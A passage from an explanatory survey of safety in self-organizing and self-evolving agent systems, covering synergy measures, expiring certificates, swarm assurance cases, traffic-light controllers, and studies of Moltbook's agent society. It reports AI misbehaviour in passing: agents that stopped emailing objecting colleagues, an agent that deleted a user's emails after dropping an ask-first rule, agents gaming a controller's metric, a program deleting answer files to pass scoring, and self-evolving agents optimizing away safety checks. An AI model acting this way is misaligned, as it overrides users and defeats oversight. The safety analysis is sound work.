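where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, t is the round and I is mutual information. A score above zero means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. Redundancy pushes the score down, because the sum counts the same information several times. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy.

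Patterns can also arise by chance or because all the agents react to the same feedback. To check for this, Riedl compared the real records with scrambled ones. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the pattern within that agent's guesses but broke any coordination with the others.

Agents played 200 games under each of three sets of instructions: the rules alone, the rules and a personality, or the rules, a personality and a request to think about what the other agents might do. Taken together, the games showed synergy under all three. Only the request to think about others produced stable group behaviour, and it also gave the agents the most distinct roles.

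However, success rates did not differ significantly. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal while contributing different things to it.

The method is better suited to research than to certifying a particular team of agents. Only about 3.5% of individual games passed the usual significance test against scrambled data, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence depends on pooling hundreds of games. The evidence also comes from a single task, and one of the main measures covers only pairs of agents. Larger language models gave similar results, but a small one mostly failed to coordinate.

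Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as a general test. Behaviour is emergent under this test only if the parts jointly carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. This is stricter than the definition used so far. In a fully magnetized piece of iron, the tiny magnets line up without an outside controller, but the direction of any one reveals the direction of all the others, so the information is redundant.

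Breaking down the information completely becomes impractical with six or more parts, so researchers usually examine pairs or use summary scores. Riedl and Rosas also point out that losing one part can destroy synergy, while redundant information survives in the remaining parts. A builder who finds a lot of synergy therefore has good reason to test the group with each agent removed in turn.

A high score doesn't show that a group is safe. The consultancy agents that stopped emailing their objecting colleagues were coordinating too.

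### Certificates that expire

All these tests describe a system as it was when somebody tested it. To show how a safety certificate for an open-ended system can expire, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, define the risk of a future output A as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at time t:

Rₜ(A) = E[harm(A) | knowledge at time t]

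The output counts as acceptably safe if this risk is at most some limit ε. The certificate fails if one future output is within the limit and a later one is above it. With a limit of 0.01, for example, it would fail if next month's outputs had an expected harm of 0.002 and next year's had 0.03.

Sheth and colleagues also conclude that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, but part of that conclusion follows from their definition of open-endedness, described earlier. Only observation can show how unpredictable a particular system is.

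Unpredictable outputs also need not be harmful. A program that invents chess openings could surprise people forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty alone doesn't imply a loss of alignment. Their formula also evaluates both outputs using only today's knowledge, which limits it. It describes a case where a careful assessor would already refuse to certify next year's outputs, but a danger nobody can yet imagine would not raise today's estimate.

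The practical advice doesn't depend on the definition. Three hundred clean runs apply only to the same agents under the same conditions, so the results become less relevant as a system changes itself. Even a small change can matter, as in a case Sheth and colleagues cite, where an agent's memory overfilled, it dropped an instruction to ask first, and it started deleting a user's emails. They recommend testing continuously and changing the tests as the system changes.

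### What an assurance case contains

Engineers bring such evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it, so that other people can examine both. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out how to build one for a swarm. Their example is a cloakroom where robots store and return people's jackets at public events. The process has six stages, and builders can go back to an earlier one whenever they find a problem:

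1. Describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards, such as robots blocking an important route.
2. Set numerical safety requirements, including some for when robots fail.
3. Decide which conditions the tests must cover and what to measure.
4. Design or evolve the robots' behaviour.
5. Check each requirement by a suitable method and log the result.
6. Test the real swarm in a safe setting, and record how everyday use is likely to differ from the tests.

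Many of the requirements apply to the swarm as a whole. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary at any time outside the delivery area, and the swarm must have fewer than one hard collision a day. Others apply to individual robots, which must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. Further requirements cover partial failures, including when 10% of the robots lose communication and when half the wheel motors fail in 50% of the robots. Half-working robots like these caused Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm a lot of trouble.

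Abeywickrama and colleagues match the method to each requirement. A probabilistic model suits the limit on stationary robots, because it can show how long robots stay in each state. Physical tests or simulations suit motor faults, since a broken wheel is hard to describe mathematically.

A precise requirement can still be impossible to check in practice. A limit of fewer than one collision a day means no collisions, and 300 days without one would support the claim that at most 1% of days break the limit. But another requirement is that hard collisions increase by less than 0.1% when communication fails. If these collisions happened about once a day, confirming a difference that small would take more than five million days of operation with the fault and as many without it. A builder who notices this at the second stage can choose a limit that tests can confirm.

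*AERoS* gives guidance and examples, but it doesn't work through a complete case by following one swarm through all six stages. It also leaves out robots that learn individually. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* builds on it by using several checking methods to corroborate each other, and criticizes earlier mathematical models for not using simulation data. If a model predicts that 6% of the robots will be stationary and a simulation shows 14%, at least one is wrong, and the builder needs to know which before relying on either.

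A case for a swarm also needs to state which changes would cancel each claim. For the cloakroom, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 10% of robots are stationary | a probabilistic model that agrees with simulations | more robots, or a new program |
| at least 99% of days have no hard collision | 300 clean days in simulation, confirmed by trials on real robots | heavier loads, or a different floor |
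| the swarm keeps working with broken motors | trials with deliberate motor faults | new motors, or more robots |
| robots slow down near visitors | tests of the speed limit and of how robots detect people | a new way of detecting people |

The last claim shows why the evidence has to include assumptions. Robots can slow down near visitors only if they know where the visitors are, so *AERoS* requires everyone in the area to carry a device that gives their location. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked every requirement in simulation except this one. It could easily fail in a cloakroom, where a visitor might hand over a jacket with the device still in its pocket.

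## Keeping a running population within limits

Once the cloakroom robots have passed their tests, the builder must either freeze them, so that every robot keeps the program it was tested with, or let them continue to learn or evolve while they work.

Freezing keeps the test results relevant, but the world around the robots still changes. Many traffic lights, for example, run on timetables that engineers worked out from old traffic counts. *Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) explains that as traffic shifts over the years, the lights work less and less well, and an engineer has to carry out a slow and expensive review. Traffic can also change for just an afternoon. On a Sunday in June 2010, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe fell drastically while Germany played England in the World Cup, and a timetable for ordinary Sundays doesn't allow for that.

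Agents that keep adapting could respond to both kinds of change, but their safety certificates become invalid as they adapt. They may also adapt in ways nobody wants, like the robots that evolved to stop signalling near food.

Freezing stops learning and selection, but not self-organization. Frozen robots still react to one another, and on a busy evening they may form a kind of jam that never occurred in the tests. The builder therefore needs some way to keep the collective within limits whether or not it is frozen.

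### An observer and a controller

The main engineering approach comes from organic computing, a field that Christian Müller-Schloer, Hartmut Schmeck and others developed in Germany. It is unrelated to Softmax's organic alignment. Since nobody can work out emergent behaviour from the parts alone, *Evolutionary Design of Emergent Behavior* (Branke and Schmeck, 2008) describes a structure that supervises the whole system while it runs.

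The design adds an observer, which measures the collective, and a controller, which changes the agents' rules, settings or surroundings when the measurements leave an accepted range. Otherwise, the agents organize themselves. For the corridor robots, the observer might count stationary robots every ten seconds. If more than 10% have stopped, the controller could open a second corridor or hold new robots at the entrance. Prothmann mentions using the design for lifts, where the controller prevents several lifts in one building from bunching together.

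Prothmann applied the design to traffic lights at single junctions:

1. Detectors in the road count the cars, and the observer estimates the flow in each direction.
2. The controller looks for a stored rule that links similar flows to a signal plan.
3. If no rule fits, it uses the plan for the most similar situation it knows. Meanwhile, an evolutionary algorithm searches for a better plan and tests the candidates on a model of the traffic, not on real drivers.
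4. The new plan joins the store. The controller measures the delays the plan actually produces and corrects its estimate.

The controller can change only the length of each green phase and of the whole cycle. Engineers fix the order of the phases and the minimum green times, so two crossing streams of traffic can't get a green light at the same time, even if the search performs badly.

Prothmann simulated two junctions in Hamburg from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., using traffic recorded on a workday. The controller started with no rules and carried what it learned into the next two days. The table shows how much lower the average delay was than under the city's own timetables.

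| Junction | How the controller judged new plans | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three-armed | a standard formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| three-armed | a traffic simulation | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| four-armed | a standard formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| four-armed | a traffic simulation | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

Most of the gain came on the first day. The controller at the four-armed junction searched for a new plan with the traffic simulation about 145 times on day 1 but only 33 times on day 3, because by then it had a rule for most situations.

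The rows that use a traffic simulation may slightly overstate the controller's performance, since the same software evaluated the plans and generated the test traffic. The formula avoids this problem and gave similar results. A larger limitation is that the controller was compared with city lights that ran on timetables, as in Gershenson's study. Prothmann cites a simulation of part of Dresden by Lämmer and colleagues, in which self-organizing lights reduced delay by 9% compared with lights that already responded to traffic.

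A single controller becomes impractical as a system grows. If each of ten junctions can be in any of five traffic situations, a central controller has to handle 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, while ten local controllers handle five situations each. Prothmann therefore gives every junction its own controller and lets neighbours coordinate. These controllers form a self-organizing group themselves, and Prothmann adds a regional manager above them.

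### Late measurements, wrong measurements and agents that adapt

At the start of the morning peak, Prothmann's controller did slightly worse than the timetable at the four-armed junction, because traffic was rising so steeply that the observer's figures lagged behind it. Suppose the flow rises steadily from 400 to 1,000 cars an hour over thirty minutes, and the observer averages the last fifteen. Its average then matches the flow seven and a half minutes earlier, which is 150 cars an hour below the current flow. A shorter average would lag less but react more to random variation.

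Forecasts can make up for some of the delay. In *Using a Neural Network for Forecasting*, Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner predicted the flow at a Hamburg junction five minutes ahead. From Monday to Thursday, their forecasts were typically off by 49 cars an hour, when the flow reached as much as 1,050. They tested the forecasts separately from the controller, but a later version of the controller used forecasts and shortened travel times in simulation. Sommer and colleagues trained their network on two typical weeks, so it is probably least reliable in unusual conditions, when an early warning would be most useful.

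The controller also has to measure the right thing. Suppose it saves 5 seconds for each of 900 cars on a main road by making 30 cars on a side street wait an extra minute each. The average delay falls by about 3 seconds, so the controller counts this as an improvement. Lämmer and colleagues set a maximum red time for every stream of traffic, which the controller cannot exceed even to save time elsewhere.

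Agents may also adapt to the controller. In Prothmann's simulation, traffic followed the recorded demand however well the lights worked. Real drivers might switch to a route that had become faster, and the added traffic would reduce the gain.

Evolving agents can also come to evade the controller's measurements. Suppose the controller holds new robots at the entrance whenever more than 10% are stationary, which reduces the whole group's deliveries. A group whose robots creep forward a millimetre at a time while stuck will avoid the penalty, and selection between groups will favour it. The observer then counts only 5% of the robots as stationary while the corridor is blocked. A held-out measure, such as parcels delivered per hour, would reveal the problem. Letting only the agents or only the controller adapt at any one time also helps the builder tell which of them caused a change.

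### Shaping the attractors in advance

A builder can also try to make intervention unnecessary. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* describes guided self-organization as designing a system's dynamics so that it has particular attractors or outcomes. Its example is the random Boolean network, a set of switches that each turn on or off according to the states of other switches. Such a network usually settles into a short repeating cycle when it has few connections, but changing one switch can disturb the whole network when it has many. A designer can therefore make the network steadier by keeping the number of connections low.

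For example, the two delivery robots from the beginning stayed jammed once they had jammed, and "jammed" had a fitness of 1.3. Suppose the builder adds a rule that makes one robot back out of a jam with probability 0.5 at each step. The fitness of "jammed" falls to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, while that of "apart" rises from 0.9 to 1.4. In the long run, the robots spend about 24% of their time jammed instead of nearly all of it. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces their time jammed to about 15%.

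No observer has to notice the jam, so there is no delay. But the rule works only in conditions like those the builder had in mind. If somebody leaves a trolley behind the robots, they can't back out, and an observer would still be useful. The rule also has to stay fixed. A robot that backs out loses time, so if the robots keep evolving and are selected for their individual deliveries, selection may remove the rule.

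### Can an isolated society stay safe?

With either method, somebody outside the population decides what is acceptable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a population needs such outside guidance. They claim that no society of language-model agents can keep improving itself without contact with people and still stay as safe as it was at the start.

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. V is the human standard of safe behaviour, and Sₜ is the state of the society after round t.

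1. Before the first round, people train the agents, which puts some information about V into S₀.
2. The society is then isolated, so each state depends only on the one before it and on chance. Information can pass only along the chain V → S₀ → S₁ → S₂ and so on.
3. No step in such a chain can add information about its beginning, so

I(V; Sₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V; Sₜ)

Here *I* is mutual information, the measure Riedl used for the guessing game. The same rule applies to a photocopy of a photocopy, which can't show a detail that the first copy lost.

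But the sign is "less than or equal to", so the information need not shrink. Suppose the human standard consists of ten yes-or-no rules, each equally likely to go either way, and the agents start out knowing eight of them. They hold 8 bits of information about the standard. Discussion among themselves can't reveal the other two rules, but they could keep the eight forever in a file that nobody edits. Holding the information doesn't make them safe, though, because a society that did the exact opposite of all eight rules would also hold 8 bits.

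For the loss itself, Wang and colleagues rely on finite sampling. In each round the agents produce N outputs and train only on those. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it is missing from the whole sample is

(1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the agents' outputs is a refusal of a rare kind of dangerous request. If a training round uses a sample of 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such refusal, in which case nothing in that round directly maintains the habit. Wang and colleagues assume that when a round contains no examples of a behaviour or anything similar, the behaviour becomes less likely by some fixed fraction on average. If that fraction is a tenth, the probability of a refusal falls from 0.0010 to 0.0009, and the chance that the next round's sample contains none rises to 41%.

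This may well happen in a real language model, but it is an assumption that doesn't follow from the inequality. It also depends on the sample size. With 10,000 outputs, the refusal would be missing from fewer than one round in 20,000.

Chance also removes rare behaviour of every kind. If 1% of a society's outputs are harmful, sampling alone is far more likely to eliminate those than the safe ones. Harm can spread only if something favours it. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents find it easier to agree than to object, which may be true, but it doesn't follow from the sampling argument.

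Their measure of safety creates a further difficulty. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the ideal share v of each output with its actual share p:

D = Σ v × log₂(v / p)

Suppose there are four safe answers to a question, and the ideal is to give each of them equally often.

| | Shares of the four safe answers | Harmful answers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 25% each | 0% | 0 bits |
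| Society A | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0% | 2.99 bits |
| Society B | 22.5% each | 10% | 0.15 bits |

Society A has little variety but never does harm. By this measure it is about twenty times further from the ideal than society B, which does harm one time in ten. Under the theorem, losing variety increases the divergence, so a rising divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have become dangerous.

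The proof also assumes that every agent retrains in every round. An isolated society could instead keep one agent frozen and let it reject the others' bad training examples, much as Bailey and colleagues left their guide untrained. This would add no information about human values, but it could preserve what the society already had.

A narrower version of the claim holds despite these objections. An isolated society can't find out what people would want in situations that its original values don't cover, and it is likely to meet more of these situations as it changes. Softmax's plan for continual re-alignment would avoid this limit only to the extent that people took part in it.

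### Measurements on two closed systems

Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems for 20 rounds each, both using the small language model Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, the researchers tried to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

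Both systems got worse on both tests. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The memory system's compliance with harmful requests rose more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because its summaries repeated and reinforced mistakes.

These results show that safety can decline when nothing in the process protects it, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline, because no comparison group received the same amount of training with outside feedback. The agents were also far from safe at the start, scoring 3.6 out of 5. Neither system closely matches the theorem, in which agents retrain by imitating a sample of their own outputs.

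### What happened on Moltbook

Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, proposed a private language built from 256 symbols, and discussed how to destroy human civilization. Wang and colleagues treat the site as a closed society and these episodes as signs of its decay.

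Some episodes can be read more mildly. When one agent published a secret access key, others warned against using it and advised replacing it immediately. Wang and colleagues classify this as collusion because the agents also joked about the leak, but the advice was sound. Another agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same bland compliment about software design, which a very simple program could have done.

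Moltbook was also open to human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some got around the checks on who could post so they could run spam campaigns. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours give 1.21.

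Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, the range Li counts as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human influence, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence that people are closely involved in running an agent, since an unreliable computer could also cause it. A security breach provided a check by taking the site offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the authors active in the first six hours, a much larger share than usual, as we'd expect if people were closely involved in running them.

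Other studies found both drift and resistance to it. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their writing drifted from their stated personalities. But they also picked up each community's norms and objected when others broke them. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of posts contained instructions, and that these drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did. This is weak evidence against a steady slide into agreement. Manik and Wang identified instructions by words such as "use" and "should", so they also counted harmless advice, and they could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions.

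The site's posts may affect later models if developers train on them. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 232,000 Moltbook posts and, for comparison, on the same number of posts from Reddit, a discussion site for people. They measured truthfulness with a standard test and had another model score alignment out of 100.

| Extra training | Truthfulness | Alignment |
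|---|---|---|
| none | 36.6% | 93 |
| Moltbook, light | 23.1% | 91 |
| Moltbook, medium | 21.2% | 80 |
| Moltbook, heavy | 18.7% | 93 |
| Reddit, light | 20.9% | 93 |
| Reddit, medium | 21.3% | 75 |
| Reddit, heavy | 21.4% | 87 |

The Reddit rows show that people's writing damaged models about as much as agents' writing did. Without that comparison, it would have been easy to blame agents' writing in particular. A similar comparison in Wang and colleagues' experiments might have shown that much of the decline they found comes from further training of almost any kind.

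### Safeguards for agents that keep changing

Wang and colleagues propose several remedies but did not test them. The most direct is an outside check, using fixed rules or human reviewers, of everything the agents produce before the agents train on it. Pu and colleagues' gate worked this way for programs, where running the code shows whether an example is sound. There is no equally simple test of whether an output is consistent with human values, and people can read only a small part of the output. Someone who reads 200 outputs has an 18% chance of seeing a kind of harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

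Wang and colleagues also propose mixing some real-world data into the agents' training to keep them from settling on a false consensus. But the Reddit result suggests that exposure to people's writing doesn't protect a model unless it gives the model some information about which behaviour is acceptable.

**Checkpoints** are saved copies of the agents that a builder can return to. Suppose the builder saves one every ten rounds, a fault enters in round 43, and a test reveals it in round 60. Going back to round 40 removes the fault but also loses twenty rounds of progress. If the builder had kept only the copy from round 50, going back to it would not remove the fault.

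*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a builder can undo a change to an agent's text memory but can't precisely reverse a change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Restoring an old copy of the weights also discards everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved.

**Limits on what agents may change or share** can stop a harmful update from taking hold. Lin and colleagues warn that if agents can rewrite their own design, they can optimize away any safety check built into it. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files got around its scoring in much the same way. A builder should therefore keep checks, scores and saved copies where the agents can't write to them.

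Even a check in a safe place can miss almost every harmful change. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an agent framework that updates itself, and its security scanner blocked only one of those that came through the agent's own updates. They also sorted the threats to self-evolving agents into 25 groups and judged that 17 have no effective defence, seven have an inadequate one and one has a partial one. They are mainly concerned with deliberate attacks, but a harmful change that arises by accident can persist in the same way.

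**Records of where each change came from** help trace a fault that has already spread. Chen and colleagues stress in their safety survey that harmless information can become dangerous through reuse. Suppose an agent notes that during one shop's sale it may refund small orders without asking. A later summary shortens this to "refund without asking". If the note feeds three summaries and each summary reaches four other agents, there are 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 items to find, and deleting the original note still leaves 15.

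| Safeguard | What it can miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| outside check on training data | rare harms, and values that are hard to test | worked for programs in Pu and colleagues' experiments; Wang and colleagues did not test it for values |
| checkpoints and rollback | faults older than the saved copies, and harm already done in the world | proposed by Wang and colleagues without a test |
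| limits on changes and sharing | harmless-looking updates that become harmful later | much studied, but one scanner stopped only 1 of 40 attacks in Lin and colleagues' test |
| records of origin | copies outside the recorded system | Chen and colleagues find tests of parts of the process, but few of complete repair |

Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers. Most of the work deals with what agents may store or use and with containing faults where they appear. Few studies repair everything derived from a bad update or test whether the agents stay safe once they start adapting again.

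The second test matters because a rollback leaves the cause in place. If Mitri and colleagues restored their robots to generation 16, the robots would signal near food again. But with the same crowded food source and the same scoring, they would probably stop within about thirty more generations. The builder would have to change those conditions before restarting evolution, and then keep measuring the signals for at least that long.
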